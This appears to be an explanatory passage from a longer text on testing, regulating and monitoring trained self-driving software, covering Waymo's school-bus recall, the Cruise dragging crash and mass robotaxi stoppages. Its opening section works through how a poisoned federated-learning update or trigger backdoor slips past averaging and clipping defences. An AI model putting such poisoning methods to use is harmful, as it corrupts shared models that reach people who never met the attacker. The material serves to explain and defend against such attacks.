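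### Training a model together

In *federated learning*, each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server. The server averages the changes from $n$ vehicles and distributes the new model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change that vehicle $i$ sends for the parameter $\theta$. The recordings stay in the car, which protects privacy and saves bandwidth but prevents the server from inspecting them. An attacker who controls a vehicle can train on wrong labels or send made-up numbers.

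Suppose 99 honest vehicles each send a change of +0.01 and one dishonest vehicle sends −5.99. The average is −0.05, so one vehicle has reversed the change and made it five times as large. The server can prevent this by limiting each contribution, for example to 0.02 in either direction. The average is then +0.0097, close to the +0.01 it would have been without the attacker.

Such limits can also suppress honest updates. If one car in a hundred has encountered a kangaroo, its update may look unusual too, and the server then loses some of that rare experience. Limits also give weaker protection against a backdoor. Honest recordings don't contain the attacker's trigger, so honest vehicles may send changes close to zero for the parameters that respond to it. If one attacker among 100 vehicles sends −0.02 every round, the average moves by only −0.0002 each time, but the total after 1,000 rounds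 is −0.2.

In collaborative perception, a dishonest vehicle has to stay nearby and keep sending false data to mislead others. In federated learning, a poisoned update stays in the shared model after the attacker has left the road, and the server distributes that model to cars that were never within the attacker's radio range.

In 2024, Sonakshi Garg and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on a model that predicts a vehicle's path. One attack made the predictions worse overall while sending updates that looked normal. Another changed the predicted path only when a trigger appeared, and common server defences failed to stop it. The experiments used recorded driving data, so no car followed the altered predictions.

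## Testing, approving and repairing trained driving software

A company that finds a flaw in its driving software can send a new version to the whole fleet within days, but it must first show that the new version is better. This is fairly simple for the brake controller that mixes up miles and kilometres. An engineer reproduces the bug, finds and corrects the wrong conversion, and reruns the tests. Tests of unrelated functions should give the same results as before, so any difference is a sign of a side effect.

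Suppose a car fails to detect a cyclist in a rain cape. The engineers can usually reproduce the failure by replaying the recording, but they won't find a faulty line of code. They search the fleet's recordings for similar cyclists, have people label them, and decide whether to add them to the training data, lower the detection threshold or write a separate rule to handle such cases. Retraining may change any of the model's parameters, so they then have to check that the new version can still do everything the old one could.

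A retrained model can have a better total score and still fail on cases the old model handled correctly. If the old model missed 1,000 of 100,000 test cyclists and the new one misses 900, the retraining may have fixed 300 misses and caused 200 new ones. Few people would object if the new misses were scattered over unusual images, but if most were cyclists next to buses, the company would have replaced one weakness with another. Developers therefore keep a separate set of test cases for each known problem, but they can't do this for problems they haven't discovered.

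Programmers rerun old tests after an ordinary patch because patches, like retraining, can break things that used to work. They can often trace which functions use a changed line and concentrate the tests there, but they can't narrow the tests this way after retraining a model. Some wrong decisions don't require retraining, and an engineer can fix them in an afternoon by changing a threshold or a planning rule.

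### One image runs every line

Software testers commonly measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that ran at least once during the tests. If a brake controller has one branch for dry roads and another for ice, and nobody tested ice, testers can see the omission in the coverage figure.

A neural network has hardly any branches of this kind. A typical unit in it computes

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)$$

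where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are inputs and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are parameters from training. The program repeats this calculation, with more inputs, for every unit and every image. A single blank image therefore runs practically every line. A network with random parameters also reaches full coverage, using the same code as a network that recognises cyclists.

In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed counting a network's units instead of lines of code, using a measure called neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen level in at least one test. Neuron coverage does vary with the test images, but a unit that was active in one test may still contribute to a wrong answer when a different combination of units is active. A network with 1,000 units, each either active or inactive, has up to $2^{1000}$ combinations, or about $10^{301}$. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues reported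 in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage did not make tests better at finding defects.

Full code coverage proves little about ordinary programs either. Any test will run the single line containing the faulty speed conversion, but only a tester who knows the right answer will notice the mistake. Coverage is still useful for ordinary programs because each branch usually represents a case that a programmer thought of and can check. No programmer thought through the cases inside a trained network one by one, so developers instead run the network on large samples of real or simulated road scenes and count the failures.

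### Three divided by the miles

Counting has a limit of its own. Suppose fatal crashes happen at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, independently of one another. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

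If no failures occur in n trials or miles, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below one death per 100 million miles, which is a little better than the rate for American drivers, a fleet has to cover about 300 million miles without a death. By the same rule, if the retrained model detects the cyclist in all 60 test recordings of cyclists in rain capes, its miss rate for such cyclists could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%.

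Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation for cars in 2016, using the American death rate of the time, and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A commercial fleet can cover it much sooner. Waymo's total was over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June, an increase of up to four million miles a week. At that pace, 300 million miles take about a year and a half.

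If one death occurs, the upper bound rises to $4.74/n$, so the fleet must drive 474 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as the target, averaging one death per 200 million miles, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death.

The formula also assumes that all the miles come from the same system under the same conditions. A year and a half of robotaxi service doesn't meet that assumption, because companies replace the software every few weeks or months. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025. A release that stayed on the road for seven weeks would have collected 14 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 21 deaths per 100 million miles. Successive releases share most of their code and training data, so miles driven by earlier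 releases surely provide some evidence about the current one, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much.

When a driving service enters a new city, its inputs change even if its software does not. Waymo's safety figures come from five older service areas, none of which has winters like those in Denver, one of its new cities. By July 2026 the company had also begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Waymo reviews its software before each deployment, but the review is a forecast of how the software will perform, and the company has not yet driven enough miles in the new conditions to check it.

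An attacker undermines the calculation more thoroughly. If someone puts up a hundred copies of a sign that one model misses, the failure rate over the previous 300 million miles doesn't predict the failure rate on those streets. Certified bounds help only against the kinds of change they cover.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any driverless fleet. Over 271.3 million miles, it reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes instead of 58. Three crashes over that distance give an upper bound on the crash rate of 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference for crashes of this severity.

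The evidence is much weaker for deaths alone. Federal crash data from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. It is hard to blame the robotaxi for that, but Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles. The fleet may well be far safer than that, but it hasn't yet driven enough miles to show it.

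Individual cities show the effect of small numbers. Waymo reports no crash with a serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, which the company presents as a reduction of 100% in each:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

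In Atlanta the upper bound is higher than the human rate, so a car with a perfect score there could still be worse than a human driver.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison with data from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes of the kind a driver would normally report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. To make the figures comparable, the institute had to judge which of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles a reasonable person would have reported, and it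 counted 22% of them.

Both comparisons use average human drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone. Road types also differ. Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slow crashes injure fewer people. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where it drives most and leaves out freeways. In May 2026 it suspended its freeway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites, so it evidently didn't consider its record on city streets enough evidence for freeways.

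A crash count can also leave out the decision that mattered. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school. The robotaxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and Waymo calculates that an attentive human would have hit her at 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That comparison takes the initial 17 mph as given, so it doesn't assess whether the car should have been going slower. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including their speed.

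### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the children are clear. Waymo's cars began breaking this rule after an update. Crash statistics could not have revealed the problem because nobody was hit.

Waymo described the failure in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 added a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The new prediction method may have been better overall,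 but it caused trouble in combination with the older feature, which is a common way for ordinary software to fail too.

The first event that Waymo later traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. NHTSA gives the same date for an incident in Atlanta, in which a robotaxi stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and past its whole left side while children were getting off. The agency learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It considered similar earlier incidents very likely because the fleet drives so many miles.

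In October, Waymo's engineers analysed why such events had become more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release. The rollout began on 5 November and finished on 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. The fixed software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

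On 20 November the Austin school district (Austin ISD) sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Cameras on its buses had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one recording, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some cars didn't get the updates until 17 November, so the five later violations don't prove that the fix failed.

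The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service and called its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep driving when it has proof that its software breaks traffic rules. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo's best argument for continuing is its crash record, since people who can't get a robotaxi will often travel in a car driven by a human. That argument applies to the average trip but is weaker for trips past a school bus, where the company knew of a specific error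 and the people at risk were children on foot.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. The filing listed 12 citations linked to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. The word "recall" is a little misleading, because no car went back to a workshop and the filing mainly recorded an earlier repair.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

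NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. Shortly before eight in the morning, an empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights on and both stop arms out. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop, but it then passed the bus.

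Waymo's remote assistance staff advise the cars when the software is unsure. The car sent them the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and another car followed it. Four human drivers had already passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped. Nobody was hurt.

This sequence differs from the one in the recall. The November fix changed what the car does when its software classifies it as blocking a bus. In January, according to the NTSB's description so far, the car stopped correctly, sent the right question to a human agent and acted on the agent's wrong answer. Fixing the first cause would not have prevented the second event, although a camera on the bus would record the same violation in both cases. It is still unknown why the agent answered "No." The video may have been unclear or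 late, or the agent may have made a mistake. Another open question is why a one-word answer from an agent in Michigan was enough to override whatever had made the car stop.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) of 3 December, to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which the software or an agent may let a car pass a stopped school bus. It also asked how the cars detect and classify these buses, and how many each car had encountered. Without that count, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate from the number of violations. Waymo has said only that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week.

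By mid-January the Austin district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Five of these came in the last eight weeks, about 0.6 a week compared with 1.5 earlier, but that period included the winter holidays. The NTSB opened its investigation later that month, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further incident on 25 March.

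### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

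NHTSA's query is a request for information, and the agency has not found that the fix failed. The fact that most incidents happened after the fix is only weak evidence of failure, because the two periods differ in length and mileage. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year had passed since the fix when the query opened, and the fleet was driving more miles each week. Most incidents could therefore have happened after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply, although a complete repair would have left almost none.

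Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. An illegal pass leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues a ticket. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. If the claim is right, though, the period without citations includes the first weeks of a new school year, when Austin's cameras would have been running again.

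The public record may never show whether a trained model was at fault. The August release changed the prediction stage, where trained models are now common, so a model could plausibly have been the cause. But Waymo didn't mention one in its form and left the field for the cause blank. The remedy it described sounds more like a change to the planner's priorities, which could be a hand-written rule. NHTSA asked for the failure mechanism in December 2025. Unless the agency publishes the answer, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo patched a rule, retrained a model or did both.

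### What approval rules require

Waymo did not need federal approval for the August release. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards if it suspects a defect. Some states, such as California, also require permits for driverless service. Most other large car markets, including the EU and Japan, use type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer may sell it. Many of the technical rules come from the United Nations.

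UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system that identifies threats, reduces them and monitors vehicles already on the road. An authority audits this system and issues a certificate for up to three years, then checks how the manufacturer applied the system to each vehicle type. An annex lists threats to consider, including false V2X messages and interference with sensors. The original list was written with conventional computer attacks in mind and doesn't mention poisoned training data. A manufacturer is supposed to look beyond the list, but an auditor who works through it line by line may not ask about the training set.

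UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. It defines software as digital data as well as instructions, so a retrained model counts as an update even if the code hasn't changed. The manufacturer must record which systems each update affects and protect the update against tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. An identification number links the installed software to the approval. If an update affects anything the approval depends on, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority first.

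These rules work well for the brake controller, where engineers can list what a corrected line affects. Retraining a perception model could affect any of its outputs, and the regulation sets no limit on how many new errors a retrained model may make. If Regulation 156 had applied to Waymo's August release, an authority might have received documents on the new prediction method before the cars received the update. But it might not have thought to test how a car behaves when the software classifies the car as blocking a school bus.

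For automated driving itself, the main UN rule in force in late 2026 is Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver attends to something else. Since an amendment in 2022 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. It contains something that trained perception usually lacks, an exact requirement. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision as long as the time left before impact is greater than

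$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The first term is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay. For a difference of 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, the limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of just under 12 metres.

An authority can test on a closed track whether a car follows this rule, without knowing what is inside the software. The rule describes the car's movement rather than pixels, so it applies equally to a trained model and to hand-written code. Such a rule is possible because a motorway presents relatively few kinds of danger, and no one has a similar formula for every situation at a city junction.

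A broader UN regulation is being prepared for systems that do all the driving. The responsible working party agreed on a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote scheduled for June. New UN regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so Regulation 157 remains the benchmark for the rest of the year. The draft relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Authorities would audit the manufacturer's safety management, run their own tests and receive reports from vehicles in service. The reporting matters most for trained models, because it treats approval as provisional and allows for errors that turn up later.

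The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable training data, human oversight and protection against threats such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. However, most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, because the EU already regulates them through type approval. Instead, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Until it does, the Act does not require carmakers to test pedestrian detectors against altered images.

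The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. Its requirements could therefore apply directly to roadside equipment such as a trained traffic-signal controller, although they would not apply directly to the trained models in cars.

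## Noticing a wrong decision and reaching a safe state

A self-driving car will make some wrong decisions on the road, however carefully the company tests its software. The harm depends partly on whether the car detects the mistake in time and what it does next.

### Faults that announce themselves

A computer can detect many ordinary faults without any information about the road. If a program divides by zero, it crashes, and a second program can restart it. If a camera normally delivers an image every tenth of a second and none arrives for half a second, a timer runs out and the software treats the camera as failed. To detect errors in transmission, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from a block of data. The receiver computes it again, and a mismatch shows that some of the data changed on the way.

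A model that misses a cyclist triggers none of these checks, because its result arrives on time, is in the right format, and looks just like the result for an empty road.

Ordinary software can also be wrong without any warning, like the brake controller that mixed up miles and kilometres. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A binary computer can't store 0.1 exactly, and the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of operation the clock was off by

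$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34\ \text{s}$$

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched the wrong part of the sky. The program did not crash or raise an alarm.

Engineers can easily check a clock by comparing it with a second clock, but a complete check of an object list would itself have to recognise cyclists. Engineers can write partial checks, such as one that flags an error when a person who was 10 metres ahead a moment ago disappears from the list, but this doesn't help with someone the model never detected.

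### What a confidence of 90% should mean

A model's confidence score could serve as a warning if it were reliable. A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Nine in ten detections with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. To test this, engineers group detections with similar confidence scores and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct detections. If 800 of 1,000 detections at 0.9 are correct, the model is overconfident by ten percentage points.

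Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that dividing all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax removes much of the problem. For the cyclist at the junction, with raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.63 to 0.48. The best guess stays the same, but with a threshold of 0.5 the cyclist is left off the object list, so the engineers have to adjust the threshold too.

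Calibration is measured as an average, which can hide a group of detections where the model is dangerously overconfident. Suppose a model makes 10,000 detections at a confidence of 0.9, of which 9,000 are in daylight and 92% correct, while 1,000 are at dusk and only 72% correct. Overall, 90% are correct, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. This kind of test also covers only what the model detected, so it leaves out a cyclist the detector misses completely, who has no confidence score to correct.

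### Objects the model has never met

Another approach, *out-of-distribution detection*, is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The software computes a novelty score for each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score may be high because the classifier's confidence is low, several models disagree, or the input's internal features lie far from those of the training images.

In 2021 Robin Chan and colleagues published SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of photographs of animals and other unusual objects on or near roads. They set each detector's threshold so that it caught 95% of the pixels in these objects. At that setting, the simplest method, which looks for low softmax confidence, also flagged about 72% of the ordinary pixels. In 2023 Nazir Nayal and colleagues reduced this to about 5% with a newer type of network.

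That is a large improvement, but 5% of a two-million-pixel image is still around 100,000 false alarms. Software can ignore small scattered patches, so this number doesn't show how often the car would stop needlessly. It is also hard to estimate how many crashes would result from the 5% of unfamiliar pixels that the detector misses, because they may be the blurred edges of a cow that the car detects anyway or the whole of a small, distant object.

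For a car, the rate per image matters more. At ten images a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm in one image out of 1,000 does so 36 times an hour, which is too often for the car to stop at every alarm. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) argues that even correctly detected perception failures are too frequent for the car to make a safety manoeuvre each time. It proposes a monitor that reacts only when a failure poses a significant risk to the car's planned movement. This would reduce needless stops, but the monitor also has to distinguish which failures matter.

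### A short rule that limits the planner

Engineers can also restrict what the trained planner may do without changing the planner itself. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such restrictions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to prevent crashes caused by bad driving logic rather than by hardware failures or software bugs.

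Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to a car ahead in the same lane:

$$d_{\min} = \max\!\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

$v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. The response time $\rho$ is how long the rear car may take to start braking, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while $b_f$ is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

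Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for $\rho$, 2 m/s² for $a$, 4 m/s² for $b_r$ and 8 m/s² for $b_f$. If both cars are doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the result is

$$d_{\min} = 4.2 + 0.1 + 26.2 - 12.1 = 18.4\ \text{m}$$

The rear car must brake as soon as the gap falls below this distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows the rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than $b_f$ or reverse. A front car that runs into a stationary lorry breaks this condition, because it decelerates at much more than 8 m/s². To allow for such a crash, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as standing still, which would raise the minimum distance to 30.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this much caution would stop traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators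 to set values such as $b_f$.

Hasuo describes how to build the rule into a car. A complex planner drives for as long as the distance is safe. When the distance is about to become unsafe, a simple decision module hands control to a second controller, which does little except brake. The proof covers only the decision module and the second controller, so the planner can be a neural network that nobody understands. The guarantee still holds after the planner is retrained, which is an advantage over testing alone. But each rule covers one kind of situation, and where no rule applies, the planner drives without supervision.

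### The right formula with the wrong speed

The monitor usually gets $v_f$ and the distance from the same perception software that the planner uses. Suppose the car ahead is stationary but the software estimates its speed at 50 km/h. The safe distance is 30.5 metres, but the monitor calculates 18.4 and intervenes 12 metres too late. If the following car then brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, as the rule allows, it hits the stationary car at about 32 km/h. Braking harder, at 7 m/s², would avoid the collision by half a metre.

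If perception misses the stationary car, the monitor has no input for the formula and doesn't intervene. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) also describes the opposite error, in which a false alarm makes an RSS monitor trigger an emergency stop on a clear road.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) concludes that only sensing failures could lead to a crash if all other road users behave within RSS's limits and no other part of the vehicle fails. The proof therefore addresses planning but leaves the problem of perception, for which nobody has a comparable formula.

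A separate perception system for the monitor would help. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) studies a simple one and notes that a monitor less complex than the main system can detect only some of that system's errors. It treats a position error of about one metre, half the width of a lane, as typically dangerous because the software may then assign a car to the wrong lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on at least two independent sensing systems for every object, but their argument is weaker if those systems can fail from a common cause.

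RSS also makes a car slow down when a lorry hides part of a junction, because the hidden space may contain a road user moving at any reasonable speed. This works only if the software detects that the lorry is blocking its view. If the model mistakes a cyclist in plain view for background, this rule does not make the car slow down for the cyclist.

### Why a stopped car isn't always safe

When a monitor finds a problem and an automated vehicle can't continue safely, the vehicle should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is often a stop. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the definition only describes a stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

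Stopping is usually a good choice on a quiet side street, but on an expressway a stopped car may be hit from behind. A driver approaching at 100 km/h who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 83 metres to stop. If the driver notices the stopped car only 60 metres away, they will hit it at about 64 km/h. A robotaxi stopped outside a fire station may be in no danger itself but can endanger people waiting for a fire engine by blocking its way.

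Moving out of the way avoids these problems, but it depends on the car's perception of its surroundings. A car often needs a safe place to stop because that perception has become unreliable.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which deals mostly with what the company told regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent supplied a technical analysis. Koopman combined their timelines:

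| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters a crosswalk against the signal; the robotaxi is doing 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it has accelerated to 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her and afterwards detects her only now and then |
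| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi accelerated while a pedestrian was crossing its lane because a trained model predicted that she would have left the lane by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back into the lane. Koopman adds that California requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk.

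By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't consider collisions between other road users. According to Exponent's analysis, the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It sent the brake command about half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle.

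In the second and worse decision, the collision detector classified the crash as a side impact, after which clearing the lane can make sense. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Together, these errors led the robotaxi to keep moving.

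The car dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. One wheel spun because her body resisted the car's movement. The software registered the wheel slip as a vehicle fault and stopped the car, still without recognising that somebody was underneath. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

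Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the robotaxi was already pulling over. It had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again, which gave no person time to intervene. Koopman recommends that a robotaxi wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision and not move until its software has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the road quickly.

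Exponent found no hardware or software failure. In ISO 21448 terms, the crash resulted largely from functional insufficiencies. The evidence has limits because Cruise paid for both investigations and parts of the technical report are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what the car had hit.

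### Nearly 1,600 stops in one blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights and disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). When the signals at a junction are dark, Waymo's cars treat it as one where everyone stops and takes turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog and delayed some responses.

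GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times. People had to move about 60 of them by hand. One robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits, because the waiting time grows for as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) puts Waymo's remote assistance staff at about 70. In a hypothetical case where each request takes one person 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 140 a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, 600 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next one has to wait more than four minutes for an answer. A car that is stopped while it waits may block others, and Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were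 blocking other robotaxis.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service earlier. The two are hard to separate completely, because the software's design determined how often the cars requested help. Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park, and later announced an update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

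A larger simultaneous stoppage followed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions and some passengers stranded on an expressway. Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

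The cause remained unclear in the days after the stoppage. According to EVMagz, customer service staff blamed the network. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected a problem with cloud communication or the software that triggered a "safe stop" in each car. If they are right, each car did what its designers intended, but the designers hadn't allowed for so many cars stopping at once. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles.

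Cars can also get stuck without a reported network failure. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on 4 July 2026. An electric car with an empty battery can't pull over, even if its software is good.

### When the link goes down

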